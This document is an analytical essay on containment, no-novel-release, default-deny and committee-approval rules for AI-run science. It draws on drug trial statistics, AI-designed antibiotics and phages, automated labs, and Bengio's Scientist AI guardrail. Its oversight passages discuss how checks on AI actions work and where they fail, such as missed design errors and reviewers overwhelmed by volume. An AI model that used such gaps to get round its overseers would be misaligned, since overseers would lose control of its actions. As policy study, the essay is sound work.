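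The rule could easily prohibit too much when applied to waste. A sensitive enough instrument would probably find traces of unidentified compounds in the wastewater of almost any chemical plant, so forbidding all of them would close factories that have run for decades. The obvious solution is a threshold, like the one the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses for packaging chemicals. This is workable, but someone would have to decide how much of an unknown compound is harmless, and the rule's main attraction was avoiding that kind of judgement.

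Burning the waste on site doesn't entirely avoid the problem. Chlorinated waste that burns at too low a temperature can form dioxins, some of which are extremely toxic, so the operator would have to check the exhaust as well. Storing the waste is safer, but the amount stored would grow every year.

New feedstocks raise a similar difficulty. If a plastics factory switches from oil to recycled bottles, its new material is already common, but it carries inks, glues and food residues in a mixture that changes from one lorryload to the next. Approving "recycled plastic" once would not establish for the verifier what is in later deliveries.

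### How long trials take and how often drugs fail

After a new drug leaves the laboratory, it goes through years of trials in people. Phase 1 tests whether the drug is safe, and at what dose, in a small group of people, usually healthy volunteers. Phase 2 gives a first indication of whether it helps patients, and Phase 3 tests it on many more patients. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* reports the FDA's figures for each phase.

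| Trial phase | People | Length | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | About 70% |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| Phase 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 25% to 30% |

If 100 drugs enter Phase 1, these rates leave 70 for Phase 2, 23 for Phase 3 and about six at the end. Some industry estimates of success in Phase 3 are considerably higher, so one in ten is a reasonable round number for the whole process. At least nine in ten drugs therefore fail after doing well enough in cells and animals to enter human trials. A company that had to stop before the trials might have 100 promising molecules and no way of telling which six to ten would work.

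The work before the trials is also slow. Insilico Medicine (2026), a company that designs drugs with AI, says that early discovery usually takes 2.5 to 4 years. Wellcome's *Unlocking the potential of AI in drug discovery* (2023) puts the average for the whole process at 12 to 15 years. *The expanding role of artificial intelligence in personalised medicine* puts it at over ten years, with a cost of about $2.6 billion per approved drug. That cost is so high largely because it includes the money spent on drugs that failed.

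### What Amdahl's law implies

Speeding up one part of a job helps less and less as the other parts come to dominate. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, made this point in 1967 about machines with many processors. If a fraction p of the original time goes on work that now runs s times faster, and the rest doesn't change, then

$$\text{overall speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1 - p) + p/s}$$

Suppose that a drug takes ten years, four of them in contained work and six in clinical trials, so that p is 0.4. If AI makes the contained work ten times faster, that work takes 0.4 years and the total falls to 6.4 years, which is 1.56 times faster. A hundredfold speed-up of the contained work cuts the total to 6.04 years. Even if the contained work took no time, the six years of trials would remain, so the whole process cannot become more than 1.67 times faster.

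This calculation assumes that people run the trials themselves once the AI's permitted work ends. If the rules applied to people too, the trials would never start, so even very fast laboratory work would not produce a medicine.

If people do take over, the rules may add little delay, because an AI without restrictions would also have to wait for patients' results. Shaywitz (2026), in *AI in Drug R&D*, notes that patients "have to be treated and followed until the outcome matures", and that more computing can't make a disease progress faster. AI may help with choosing trial sites, finding suitable patients, drafting documents for regulators and managing data. None of those tasks releases a substance, so an AI bound by the rules could do them too. The rules would then mostly affect who decides to give the first dose.

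### Better candidates

Amdahl's law is about time, but AI could also improve drug development by sending better molecules into trials. If the share of drugs that get through trials rose from 10% to 20%, there would be four failures for each success instead of nine. Each trial would take just as long, but patients might get a working drug sooner because fewer failures would come before it.

The best argument for doing contained work, even when trials determine how long development takes, is probably that it can reduce the number of failures. Researchers can choose a better target or a less toxic molecule before anything leaves the site, and the benefit appears years later. Halving the number of failures per success would save far more than speeding up the chemistry by a few months.

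AI may not be improving the parts of drug development that matter most. Shaywitz co-wrote a 2026 review, led by Andreas Bender, that modelled equal improvements in speed, cost and success at different stages. Higher success rates in clinical trials, especially around Phase 2, made the most difference. Part of the reason may be that drugs fail more often in Phase 2 than in Phase 1. At the FDA's rates, approvals would rise by a factor of about 1.4 if every drug passed Phase 1 and would triple if every drug passed Phase 2. Yet much AI work goes into finding molecules that bind to a chosen protein, where data are plentiful. Public databases already list more than a million molecules with known biological activity, but only a few thousand drugs are on the market.

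Daphne Koller, who founded the AI drug company insitro, thinks the larger gap is in knowledge of disease. As Shaywitz recounts, Koller argues that we don't yet understand human biology well enough for a clever AI to find cures in what we already know, and that AI may mostly produce failures faster. She thinks a better understanding of biology could eventually shorten trials, for example by identifying the patients most likely to respond or by detecting an effect earlier. But showing that an early sign predicts how patients will do requires following them until the outcome is known.

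### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is further along in development than any other drug for which AI chose the target and generative AI designed the molecule. It is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Half of patients die within about two to four years of diagnosis.

*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how Insilico found the drug. A program called PandaOmics combined biological data from patients' tissue with published research and information about how proteins interact. It ranked the protein TNIK first among potential targets of its type. A second program, Chemistry42, proposed molecules to block TNIK. The first molecules that chemists made bound strongly to the protein, but they barely dissolved and liver extracts broke them down quickly. The team improved the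 design and tested the new molecule on cells, mice and rats. Getting from a target to a candidate drug took about 18 months.

The no-novel-release and containment rules would have permitted all of this if it had happened on one site. But drug companies commonly pay outside laboratories to run some of their tests, and sending them a new molecule would count as release. A default-deny list of substances would have stopped the project at the first synthesis and repeatedly after that, since Insilico says it makes and tests 60 to 200 molecules per project.

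Rentosertib first left containment in a Phase 1 trial with 78 healthy volunteers. In the Phase 2a trial that followed (a small early version of Phase 2), 71 patients at 22 sites in China took a placebo or one of three doses of the drug for 12 weeks. Forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath, rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients who took 60 milligrams once a day and fell by an average of 20.3 millilitres in patients on the placebo.

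This is encouraging, but each group had only about 18 people, and the trial mainly tested safety. Saintsing reports in *Machine learning drives progress in fibrosis treatment* that rentosertib gave no additional benefit to patients already taking one of the two older drugs for the disease. Side effects were infrequent and most common in people who also took nintedanib, one of those older drugs. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* lists liver toxicity, diarrhoea and low potassium among the rare side effects. Simon Cruwys, a pharmacologist who wasn't involved, told Saintsing that Insilico had relied on the industry's standard data and animal models for this disease, and that most earlier drugs had failed in later trials.

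Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reported that Insilico had decided to skip Phase 2b, the larger trial that often comes next, and go straight to Phase 3 in China. McTiernan (2026) reports in *Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial* that 320 patients at 47 centres will take rentosertib or a placebo for 52 weeks, and that the main measure is how fast their forced vital capacity declines. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that the first patient had received a dose, so the first 52-week course won't end until September 2027.

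Other companies have to wait just as long. Bristol Myers Squibb recently tested its own lung-fibrosis drug, admilparant, on about 1,255 adults, and also measured lung function after 52 weeks. *ALOFT-IPF* (Johnson, 2026) reports a statistically significant improvement over placebo at 60 milligrams twice a day, but not at 120 milligrams. It would have been hard to predict from laboratory tests that only the lower dose would succeed.

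Rentosertib's dates allow a rough check on the Amdahl calculation. According to Rentosertib Tracker's *A Watershed Moment for AI Drug Discovery*, an anonymous web page, Phase 1 began in November 2021. The first Phase 3 dose came 58 months later, more than three times the 18 months spent on discovery. Phase 3 treatment will add at least another year. The total is about 7.3 years, not counting any time between choosing the candidate and starting Phase 1. If discovery had taken the usual 2.5 to 4 years, the total would have been 8.3 to 9.8 years. Fast discovery has therefore made this project about 1.1 to 1.3 times faster.

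Biology accounts for only part of the time spent in clinical trials. According to the tracker, Phase 2a ran from July 2023 to June 2024, although each patient took the drug for only 12 weeks. More than two years then passed before the first Phase 3 dose. Recruiting patients, raising money and negotiating with regulators all take time, and AI might speed up some of this.

In the ten-year example, suppose that three of the six clinical years were delays of this kind. If AI made both the delays and the contained work ten times faster, the whole process would take 3.7 years, making it 2.7 times faster. The limit of 1.67 applies only if nothing outside the laboratory improves.

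### The trial record of AI-discovered drugs

AI-discovered drugs have done well in Phase 1, but the evidence from Phase 2 is much weaker. ProMarket describes a Boston Consulting Group analysis of about two dozen such molecules. Between 80% and 90% succeeded in Phase 1, compared with a historical average of about half. In Phase 2 about 40% succeeded, which the analysis treats as normal for the industry. At those rates, about 34 of every 100 AI-discovered drugs would succeed in both phases, compared with 20 of every 100 ordinary ones. That gain comes entirely from Phase 1, which tests whether a drug is tolerable, rather than from Phase 2, which tests whether it works.

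BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports that the data company PitchBook also found a 40% success rate in Phase 2, but reached a more favourable conclusion because it compared that rate with an industry average of 29%. Depending on the baseline, AI-discovered drugs succeed in Phase 2 either about as often as other drugs or more than a third more often.

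The sample is too small to decide between these readings. PitchBook counted only ten completed trials by companies built around AI. Even if all ten had been Phase 2 trials and four had succeeded, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

The high success rate in Phase 1 more likely reflects AI helping chemists design molecules that the body absorbs well and tolerates, which laboratory tests can measure fairly directly. PitchBook suggested that better choice of targets might explain it, but this seems doubtful because a badly chosen target usually shows up in Phase 2, when the drug fails to help patients. The companies may also have picked easier projects. *Computer-aided drug discovery*, a June 2026 review, warns against treating the presence of AI-assisted drugs in trials as evidence that AI improves success rates, since these drugs also depended on much ordinary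 chemistry and testing.

As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed. AIAIAI.FYI lists zasocitinib as the closest, with a decision due in early 2027, but people disagree about whether it counts. Nimbus, the company that discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations. The tracker also lists some earlier AI candidates that failed, including one in Phase 1 and another in Phase 2a.

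Drug candidates are accumulating faster than anyone can test them. Insilico has nominated 31, of which 13 have permission to start trials and only rentosertib has reached Phase 3. *The Power of the Gatekeeper* (Pearlman, 2026) compares Phase 2 to a slow toll booth where even fast cars have to queue. A rule that permits unlimited design and synthesis but no trials would increase the backlog of untested candidates.

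Keeping new drugs from reaching patients would also make laboratory tests harder to improve. Shaywitz argues that researchers should use what later happens to patients to refine cell and animal models, because those outcomes show which measurements predict anything useful. Without them, an AI could run millions more experiments on mice and still be unable to determine which results would hold in people.

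## What has AI achieved without releasing anything new?

AI systems have recently designed antibiotics that cure infections in mice, found an unfamiliar set of enzymes in the DNA of viruses, and cut the cost of making a protein by about 40%. None of this required giving patients or customers anything new. The results are good evidence that AI can make discoveries in containment, but much weaker evidence that the discoveries are useful, because laboratory results often fail in people or at larger scale. None of the projects ran under a formally verified specification, so it is unclear how many of the experiments a verifier would have refused.

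### Antibiotics that work in mice

James Collins's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used generative AI to look for antibiotics unlike existing ones. MIT News' *Using generative AI, researchers design compounds that can kill drug-resistant bacteria* describes two searches. For gonorrhoea, the group screened about 45 million molecular fragments on a computer and chose one, F1, that seemed to act against the bacterium. Two algorithms then built complete molecules around it. For MRSA, a drug-resistant form of *Staphylococcus aureus*, the algorithms could propose any molecule that obeyed the rules of chemical bonding. Other programs predicted which molecules would kill the bacteria, and the group discarded any that looked toxic to human cells or resembled a known antibiotic.

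| | Gonorrhoea (built around F1) | MRSA (free design) |
|---|---|---|
| Molecules designed | About 7 million | More than 29 million |
| Shortlisted for synthesis | 80 | About 90 |
| Made and tested | 2 | 22 |
| Strongly active in a dish | 1 | 6 |
| Best candidate in mice | NG1 worked against drug-resistant gonorrhoea | DN1 cleared a skin infection |

Seven active molecules out of 24 is a very good result for chemicals that nobody had made before. Karolinska Institutet (2025) adds that NG1 and DN1 showed little toxicity. NG1 also interferes with LptA, a protein that helps build the bacterium's outer membrane and that drug developers had not targeted before. But suppliers could make only two of the 80 molecules on the gonorrhoea shortlist, so designing millions of molecules was less useful than it sounds.

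A default-deny list of approved substances would have blocked all 24 molecules. The group was deliberately looking for molecules far from the familiar ones, where such a list is least useful. A no-novel-release rule looks more compatible with the project, since the tests used only dishes and mice. However, the group relied on outside suppliers for synthesis, and shipping NG1 from a supplier's plant to MIT would have counted as release.

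Searching existing chemicals is easier to reconcile with an approved list. Collins Lab's *Harnessing AI to discover & design novel antibiotics* lists a 2026 study in which AI found readily available compounds that act against drug-resistant gonorrhoea. One of them blocks an enzyme that bacteria need to build their cell walls. If the approved list included everything in the suppliers' catalogues, a default-deny rule could permit this kind of search as far as the mouse experiments, but it would not permit NG1, which was in no catalogue.

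Mice are probably a better guide for antibiotics than for lung fibrosis, because the drug has to kill the same bacterium in either species. They are still a poor guide to rare side effects in people. Phare Bio, a non-profit that works with the group, is modifying NG1 and DN1 to prepare them for further tests, and both would then have to pass human trials. According to MIT News, Collins told the *Financial Times* that AI is already fairly good at producing molecules that work in a dish, which seems about right.

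### Viruses that infect only bacteria

Researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used AI to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. King, Driscoll and colleagues (2025) report in *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* that 16 of about 300 designs produced working viruses. A mixture of these killed three strains of *E. coli* that had become resistant to the natural virus the designs were based on.

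Doctors sometimes use phages to treat infections that antibiotics can't cure, so this work could eventually be important. But the team had tested the phages only on bacteria in the laboratory. Nobody had shown that the phages would survive in a patient long enough to help, or that bacteria wouldn't become resistant to them too.

Containment has to be better for a virus than for a chemical because a leaked phage, unlike a leaked drug, can multiply wherever it finds the right bacteria. The team therefore relied partly on a biological barrier, choosing a virus whose natural form infects only certain *E. coli*. It also kept viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of the AI's training data. These choices are a good reason to expect the new phages to be harmless to people, but they fall well short of the proof that Dickson thought was hopeless. A strict verifier would have had to reject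 the synthesis or accept the barrier without proof.

### An enzyme system with no known function

Anthropic ran a search in which its AI model, Claude, handled no physical material. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced the result in September. According to Constantin's *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (2026), the company's scientists gave Claude a database of 1.9 billion groups of related proteins and told it to find new systems involving reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA.

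The search lasted 21.5 hours and took 949 sessions, in which one AI agent carried out a task and another reviewed it. The agents found about 200,000 groups of these enzymes, scored 3,564 families of proteins that might work with them, and sent 19 reports to the scientists. One report came from a side investigation, in which an agent reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme noted that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye", then counted the repeats and checked the literature for anything similar.

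The system, which Anthropic calls ART, consists of the enzyme, a neighbouring gene and a row of 3 to 21 short DNA repeats. The repeats resemble those of CRISPR, the bacterial immune system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool, but ART lacks the genes that accompany CRISPR. Anthropic's scientists showed in the laboratory that the repeats produce a set of distinct short RNAs. They had not shown that the enzyme is active or uses those RNAs, and they don't know what the system does. *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) points out that it may turn out to have no practical use. Biologists noticed CRISPR as an odd repeat in 1987, and regulators didn't approve the first CRISPR medicine until 2023.

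Anthropic's biology project came close to meeting a containment rule, though no one had imposed one on the AI. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) quotes the company as saying that people do all the laboratory work, handle no pathogens that can infect humans, and work only at the lowest two of the four standard biosafety levels. The article also notes that Anthropic's announcement doesn't describe any outside oversight of the laboratory.

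Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, disputes how much of the discovery was Claude's. According to Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* (2026), Mestre had studied the same system for four years, and the Copenhagen team had often used Claude and given it important findings. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team couldn't read them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

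If two groups found the same system, it is more likely to be real. The dispute matters because supporters of strict rules want to know how much an AI can discover if it is only allowed to read. If people steered the search closely, this case is weaker evidence on that question than the 949 sessions suggest.

An enzyme can also be extremely useful without becoming a medicine. Anthropic gives the example of Taq polymerase, which scientists found in a bacterium from a Yellowstone hot spring and which became the basis of PCR, the standard method for copying DNA. Laboratories use it indoors, in sealed tubes. A no-novel-release rule would have stopped its discoverers from sending anyone the first sample, but other laboratories could have made their own from the published sequence, which is much easier for an enzyme than for most drugs.

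Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that Claude designed proteins to attach to 15 targets and succeeded with 14. Two outside firms made and tested the proteins, so Anthropic only had to send them the designs. Adaptyv Bio, one of the firms, judged Claude "at least expert-level" at running protein-design tools, but said that AI can't yet solve all diseases. A protein that attaches to its target is a starting point for a drug, and most of what could go wrong comes later. Anthropic observes that most recent AI discoveries have come in areas where people can check the results relatively quickly, which are also the areas that strict rules would restrict least.

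### A cheaper way to make a familiar protein

The work that best fits all three rules is probably a project by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks on cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins without living cells. Technicians break open *E. coli*, keep the machinery from inside, and add DNA for the protein they want along with salts, sugars and other ingredients. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5 choose the mixtures, while Ginkgo's robots in Boston made them and measured how much protein they produced. GPT-5 then used the results to design the next batch.

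Over six months the robots tested about 36,000 mixtures, usually with four samples of 0.02 millilitres each, so the whole search used only about three litres of liquid. The product was a green fluorescent protein that biologists have used for years.

The best mixture produced the protein for $422 a gram, compared with $698 for the previous record. Each litre of the mixture cost about 23% less and yielded 27% more protein, and these two improvements contributed about equally to the saving.

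It is hard to say how much credit GPT-5 deserves for this. The record it beat came from another laboratory's published figures, so the two mixtures weren't tested side by side. Halfway through, Ginkgo's staff improved the cell extract and changed the DNA, while the team gave GPT-5 access to the internet and to the previous record holders' paper. The largest improvement in performance came after all of these changes.

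The project also had a modest form of default-deny. Before the robots ran anything, software checked that each design used only listed ingredients, in permitted volumes, with the required controls. Ginkgo's staff wrote the robots' instructions, and GPT-5 could only fill in the recipe. When GPT-5 suggested ingredients that weren't on the list, the staff bought the ones they could find and added them. Several ended up in the best mixtures, so a fixed list would probably have given a worse result. Extending the list was easy because these were ordinary laboratory chemicals.

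However, the check missed serious design errors in two of the 480 plates in the main rounds. On one, GPT-5 had tried to change the volume of a fixed ingredient to make room for others, and the wells received too much liquid. The team then added a rule to prevent this. On the other, a unit conversion mistake left every well with nothing but two sugars. Two errors in 480 is an excellent record for this kind of work, and neither did any harm. But the team discovered the missing rule by running the faulty plate, which would be dangerous in work with explosives.

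The cheapest mixture yielded 3.04 grams of protein per litre in small tubes but only 0.29 with the same volume in the wells of a standard plate, probably because less oxygen reaches the liquid in a well. A factory tank would change the oxygen supply again, so someone still has to show that the mixture saves money there. When the team used one of its other top mixtures to make 12 different proteins, only six appeared clearly in a standard test, and a second test detected nine. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the result covers one protein and one system, and that people had to improve the protocols and handle the ingredients.

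This work can be useful without any new material leaving the laboratory. It produces a recipe that any laboratory able to buy the ingredients can follow to make proteins already in use.

### New materials that may not have been new

The A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, is the best-known attempt to have AI and robots make new materials. Software chose compounds that computer models predicted would be stable but that nobody seemed to have made. Robots mixed powders, heated them in furnaces and X-rayed the products. Each crystal scatters X-rays in its own pattern, so the software compared the measured pattern with the expected one to check how much of the target had formed. If there was too little, it tried another recipe. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported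 that the laboratory made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempts in 17 days.

Leeman and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined the X-ray data and concluded that none of the compounds was new. The most common problem was the arrangement of the atoms. The predictions often put two metals in separate, regularly repeating positions, but in the samples the metals had probably mixed at random over the same positions, and chemists already knew of those mixed compounds. The two arrangements can give very similar X-ray patterns, and the automated analysis couldn't reliably distinguish them. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project, accepted that a person could analyse the patterns better, but defended the laboratory as a demonstration that machines could plan and carry out syntheses on their own.

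That defence is reasonable as far as it goes, since the robots did make real compounds with little help. But the error shows a problem with a no-novel-release rule, which requires somebody to know whether a substance is new. The A-Lab's software mistook known compounds for new ones, so a verifier that relied on it would have blocked the release of known materials. The opposite mistake would let a new material out because it was taken for a known one. A containment rule avoids both problems because it applies to all materials, new or known.

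Later laboratories have had more success when they looked for performance instead of novelty. *A multimodal robotic platform for multi-element electrocatalyst discovery*, published in 2025 by Ju Li's group at MIT, describes a system that combines AI models with robots and can draw on the scientific literature when it chooses experiments. Over three months, the system explored more than 900 chemical compositions and ran 3,500 electrochemical tests to look for a better catalyst for fuel cells that run on formate salts. The best catalyst contained eight elements and gave 9.3 times as much power per dollar as pure palladium.

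A misidentified crystal would matter much less here, because the group measured the power from a working fuel cell. All of this work could happen on one site. The remaining questions were how long the catalyst lasts in ordinary use and whether a factory could make it consistently. The catalyst would also have to leave the site inside any fuel cell that a company sold, as perovskite would inside a solar panel.

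### Robots that handle known parts

Factory robots can be useful without inventing anything. Google DeepMind announced its Gemini Robotics 2.5 model on 10 November 2026. The company reported that, in a proof of concept, a humanoid robot running its models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. The parts were already in use, so a rule against releasing anything new would not have affected the trial.

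That figure is less impressive on a production line than in a laboratory. At that rate, a robot that handles 1,000 parts in a shift would fail about 40 times, and if failures are independent, its chance of handling 20 parts in a row without a failure is only about 44%. Someone would have to show that the robot could do better or that workers could deal with the failures cheaply enough.

A success rate also doesn't measure safety. A robot can fail at its task by dropping a door handle without hurting anyone, or pack every part correctly and still hit a worker who walks behind it.

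### An AI that proposes but doesn't act

Some researchers would restrict the AI itself rather than the substances it may handle. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped develop modern neural networks, wants to build systems that explain the world without acting in it. In *AI Scientists*, he compares such a system to a theoretical physicist who reads everything, including other people's experimental results, but never does an experiment. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea into a research plan for a system called Scientist AI.

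The design has two parts. One generates theories that could explain the data and gives each a probability, with simpler theories starting out ahead. The other answers questions by averaging over the theories. If θ stands for a theory, the probability that an action causes harm is

$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{action, data}) = \sum_{\theta} P(\text{harm} \mid \text{action}, \theta)\, P(\theta \mid \text{data})$$

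Nobody can list every possible theory, so neural networks would have to approximate the calculation. Bengio argues that their approximation converges to the correct answer as they get larger and train for longer. That is encouraging in the long run, but we can't use it to work out how wrong a particular network is today.

Scientist AI could help choose experiments as well as explain them. A standard approach is to look for the experiment where the theories' predictions differ most. Suppose two theories of how a new antibiotic works are equally likely. If both predict that a mutant bacterium will die, seeing it die doesn't help you choose between them. If one theory gives the mutant a 90% chance of survival and the other gives it 10%, a single clear result would raise your confidence in one of them from 50% to 90%. The system can calculate how informative an experiment would be from its predictions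 alone, and a person can then decide whether to run it.

Much of the work in this section could have happened this way. Anthropic's agents searched a database and wrote reports for people, although they were goal-pursuing agents, which Bengio and colleagues want to avoid. The MIT group's algorithms produced lists of molecules, and people chose which ones to make. GPT-5 is the main exception, because its designs went to the robots after passing the software's checks. But Ginkgo ran about 580 plates in six months, or roughly three a day, so a person could have checked each one without slowing the project much. For experiments of this size, the AI's physical autonomy seems to matter less than its ability to design them.

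This could change as laboratories get faster. If an AI proposed 10,000 experiments a day and each depended on the result of the one before, the person approving them would either slow the work down or stop reading them properly.

A system that only answers questions can still influence the world through the people who read the answers. To address this, Bengio and colleagues propose training the system on an objective that doesn't depend on its effects and restricting it to hypothetical questions. In the earlier post, Bengio treats the part that generates theories as the safest, because the part that answers questions could tell someone how to achieve a harmful goal. But a theory of why some chemicals are poisonous can also help a poisoner, even if nobody asks the system a question about it.

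Bengio and colleagues also want to use Scientist AI as a guardrail for other AI systems. It would estimate the chance that a proposed action causes harm, and block the action if that chance exceeded a limit set by people. The guardrail would be less pessimistic than Cohen and Hutter's agent, which judges a plan by the worst prediction of any theory it still considers plausible. Suppose a theory with a probability of 1% predicts that a new drug will certainly destroy the patient's liver, and all the other theories predict no harm. The pessimistic agent would treat liver failure as certain if it still considered that theory plausible, while the guardrail would put the risk at 1%.

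With a limit of one in a thousand, the guardrail would refuse the drug too. It could approve the drug only after new evidence made the alarming theory at least ten times less likely. Tests on liver cells and animals might provide some of that evidence, but for many drugs the most informative experiment would be giving a small dose to a volunteer.

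## Does an approval process for exceptions reduce the verification burden or only move it?

Omohundro proposed that people approve new DNA. A synthesis machine would print only sequences digitally signed by an authority. Some signatures would come from a government database of safe sequences, and the rest from a committee that oversees new research. For familiar DNA, this greatly reduces the verification burden (the work of establishing that an action is safe, whoever does it). For new DNA, it moves most of the burden from a computer to the committee. US regulators already run similar processes for chemicals and drugs, and the chemical reviewers are years behind.

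### One request, step by step

Suppose an AI asks a synthesiser to print a 1,200-letter gene for an enzyme that might break down plastic. A secure chip in the synthesiser calculates a short fingerprint of the sequence and looks for a matching signature. If the gene is in the database, the chip finds a signature, checks it in a fraction of a second and starts printing.

If the gene is new, the chip blocks it and the laboratory applies to the committee. The members read what the enzyme is for, compare it with known toxins and find out who will handle it. They may ask for more tests. If they approve, they sign the fingerprint with a key that only the committee holds. The laboratory resubmits the sequence, the chip verifies the signature and the machine prints the gene.

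Omohundro would add sensors that delete the chip's keys if anyone tampers with it. Phones already contain similar secure chips, so engineers could plausibly prove that a DNA printer with such a chip never prints unsigned DNA.

The signature is valid only for that exact sequence. Each of the 1,200 positions could hold three other letters, so the gene has 3,600 variants that differ by one letter and about 6.5 million that differ by two. Protein engineers improve enzymes by testing variants, so the committee would have to sign whole families of variants at once or review a very long list one by one.

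### What the committee has to decide

The objection to this scheme is that the committee must now decide whether the new gene is harmful. People proposed blunt rules because nobody could answer that question reliably, and requiring the committee's approval doesn't make it easier to answer.

In the earlier notation, P is the set of actions the rule permits and S is the set that is actually safe. If the committee approves a set of exceptions E, the machine will carry out anything in P or E, so the arrangement is sound only if

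$$P \cup E \subseteq S$$

A proof about the chip shows that the machine prints nothing outside P and E. Whether E lies inside S depends entirely on the committee. Suppose the committee receives 1,000 requests, ten of them dangerous, and has a 95% chance of catching each dangerous one. It then has a 40% chance of signing at least one of them, which the machine would print even if it worked perfectly.

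The scheme can still work even if Dickson is right to doubt that DNA can be proven safe, because a committee can act on good evidence without a proof. But the scheme's supporters then lose the guarantee of safety for the sequences that worried them most.

### When an approval saves work

Judging only the exceptions saves the committee work, which is one defence of it, but the share of work saved is usually smaller than the share of requests skipped, because exceptions are usually harder to judge. If 95% of a laboratory's orders are in the database and would take a reviewer a minute each, while the other 5% take an eight-hour day each, the database removes 95% of the decisions but only about 4% of the work.

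An approval saves much more work when it covers many later uses. In the United States, a company that wants to sell a new industrial chemical must first notify the Environmental Protection Agency under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA). The American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade association, explains in *The TSCA Backlog* (2026) that a chemical that clears the full review can join a public inventory, after which companies can make it without a standard limit on volume. The US framework for screening DNA orders had a similar shortcut, according to a summary by the Center for Health Security (2025). DNA suppliers could exempt a sequence that matched a listed hazard but posed no known risk of disease or poisoning, so one finding could apply to many orders.

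This helps less with discovery, where most new substances have only a few uses. Insilico abandons nearly all the molecules it makes. One safe use also doesn't guarantee that the next will be safe. EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA* explains that an exemption for making a chemical in small volumes covers only the company that applied, and any other manufacturer has to send its own notice. EPA also writes rules that require companies to notify it before they use a chemical in a significantly new way. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) counts 64 final and 56 proposed rules of this kind in the first half of 2026.

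### Asking a smaller question

Reviewers can also approve an experiment instead of a substance, which seems to be the best reply to the objection. Before a drug's first trial, reviewers only have to judge whether a few dozen volunteers can reasonably take a small dose under supervision, not whether the drug is harmless to everyone who might take it. The results then help them judge the next step. This reduces the burden because the experiment supplies information that no one could have worked out beforehand.

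The EPA does something similar with chemicals. Between the June 2016 amendments to the law and April 2025, it completed 2,267 reviews. It let companies sell 34% of the chemicals without restrictions and 44% with restrictions, in some cases until the company supplied more data. It blocked 1%, and companies withdrew the remaining 21%. The low-volume exemption is another stage, since it caps production at 10,000 kilograms a year.

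Staging works if harm appears quickly and stays small. In 2006, researchers in London gave six healthy volunteers TGN1412, an experimental antibody, at one five-hundredth of a dose that had seemed safe in monkeys. All six survived but suffered multiple organ failure. The UK regulator had approved the trial. The small first stage limited the harm to six people, and the researchers could have limited it to one by waiting to see how the first volunteer responded.

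Staged approval works only if harm at an early stage stays small and appears before the next approval. Harm from a virus that spreads between people doesn't stay small, which is why some risky pathogen research has had a separate federal review. Harm from the carcinogen in valsartan tablets would appear too late, because cancers take years to develop. A substance that goes through four stages also needs four approvals, so the committee has less to establish each time but has to meet more often.

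### Who answers for a mistake

People can hold a named committee responsible for its decisions, which is difficult to do with a world model. Bergeson (2026), in *NGOs Challenge EPA Approval of Two New Chemicals*, reports that two non-governmental organisations sued in August 2026 over two chemicals that EPA had approved for making semiconductors. Companies can also challenge refusals in court. In fiscal year 2024, EPA issued ten orders that kept chemicals off the market, and a federal appeals court threw out nine of them.

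Lawsuits can correct mistakes, but they don't reduce the burden, because judges and lawyers have to go over the evidence again. Reviewers are also hard to hold responsible if they don't explain their reasoning. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, interviewed 19 manufacturers for its report *New Chemicals Program* (2025). One complained that EPA had judged its chemical by comparison with similar ones and refused to identify them.

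A committee's decisions can also change when the science hasn't. EPA allowed 66% of the chemicals it finished reviewing in fiscal 2019 onto the market without restrictions, but only 14% of those it finished reviewing in 2023. It denied none of the 309 exemption applications it completed in 2019, but 119 of the 304 it completed in 2022. The mix of chemicals may have changed, but it is unlikely to have become so much more dangerous in three or four years.

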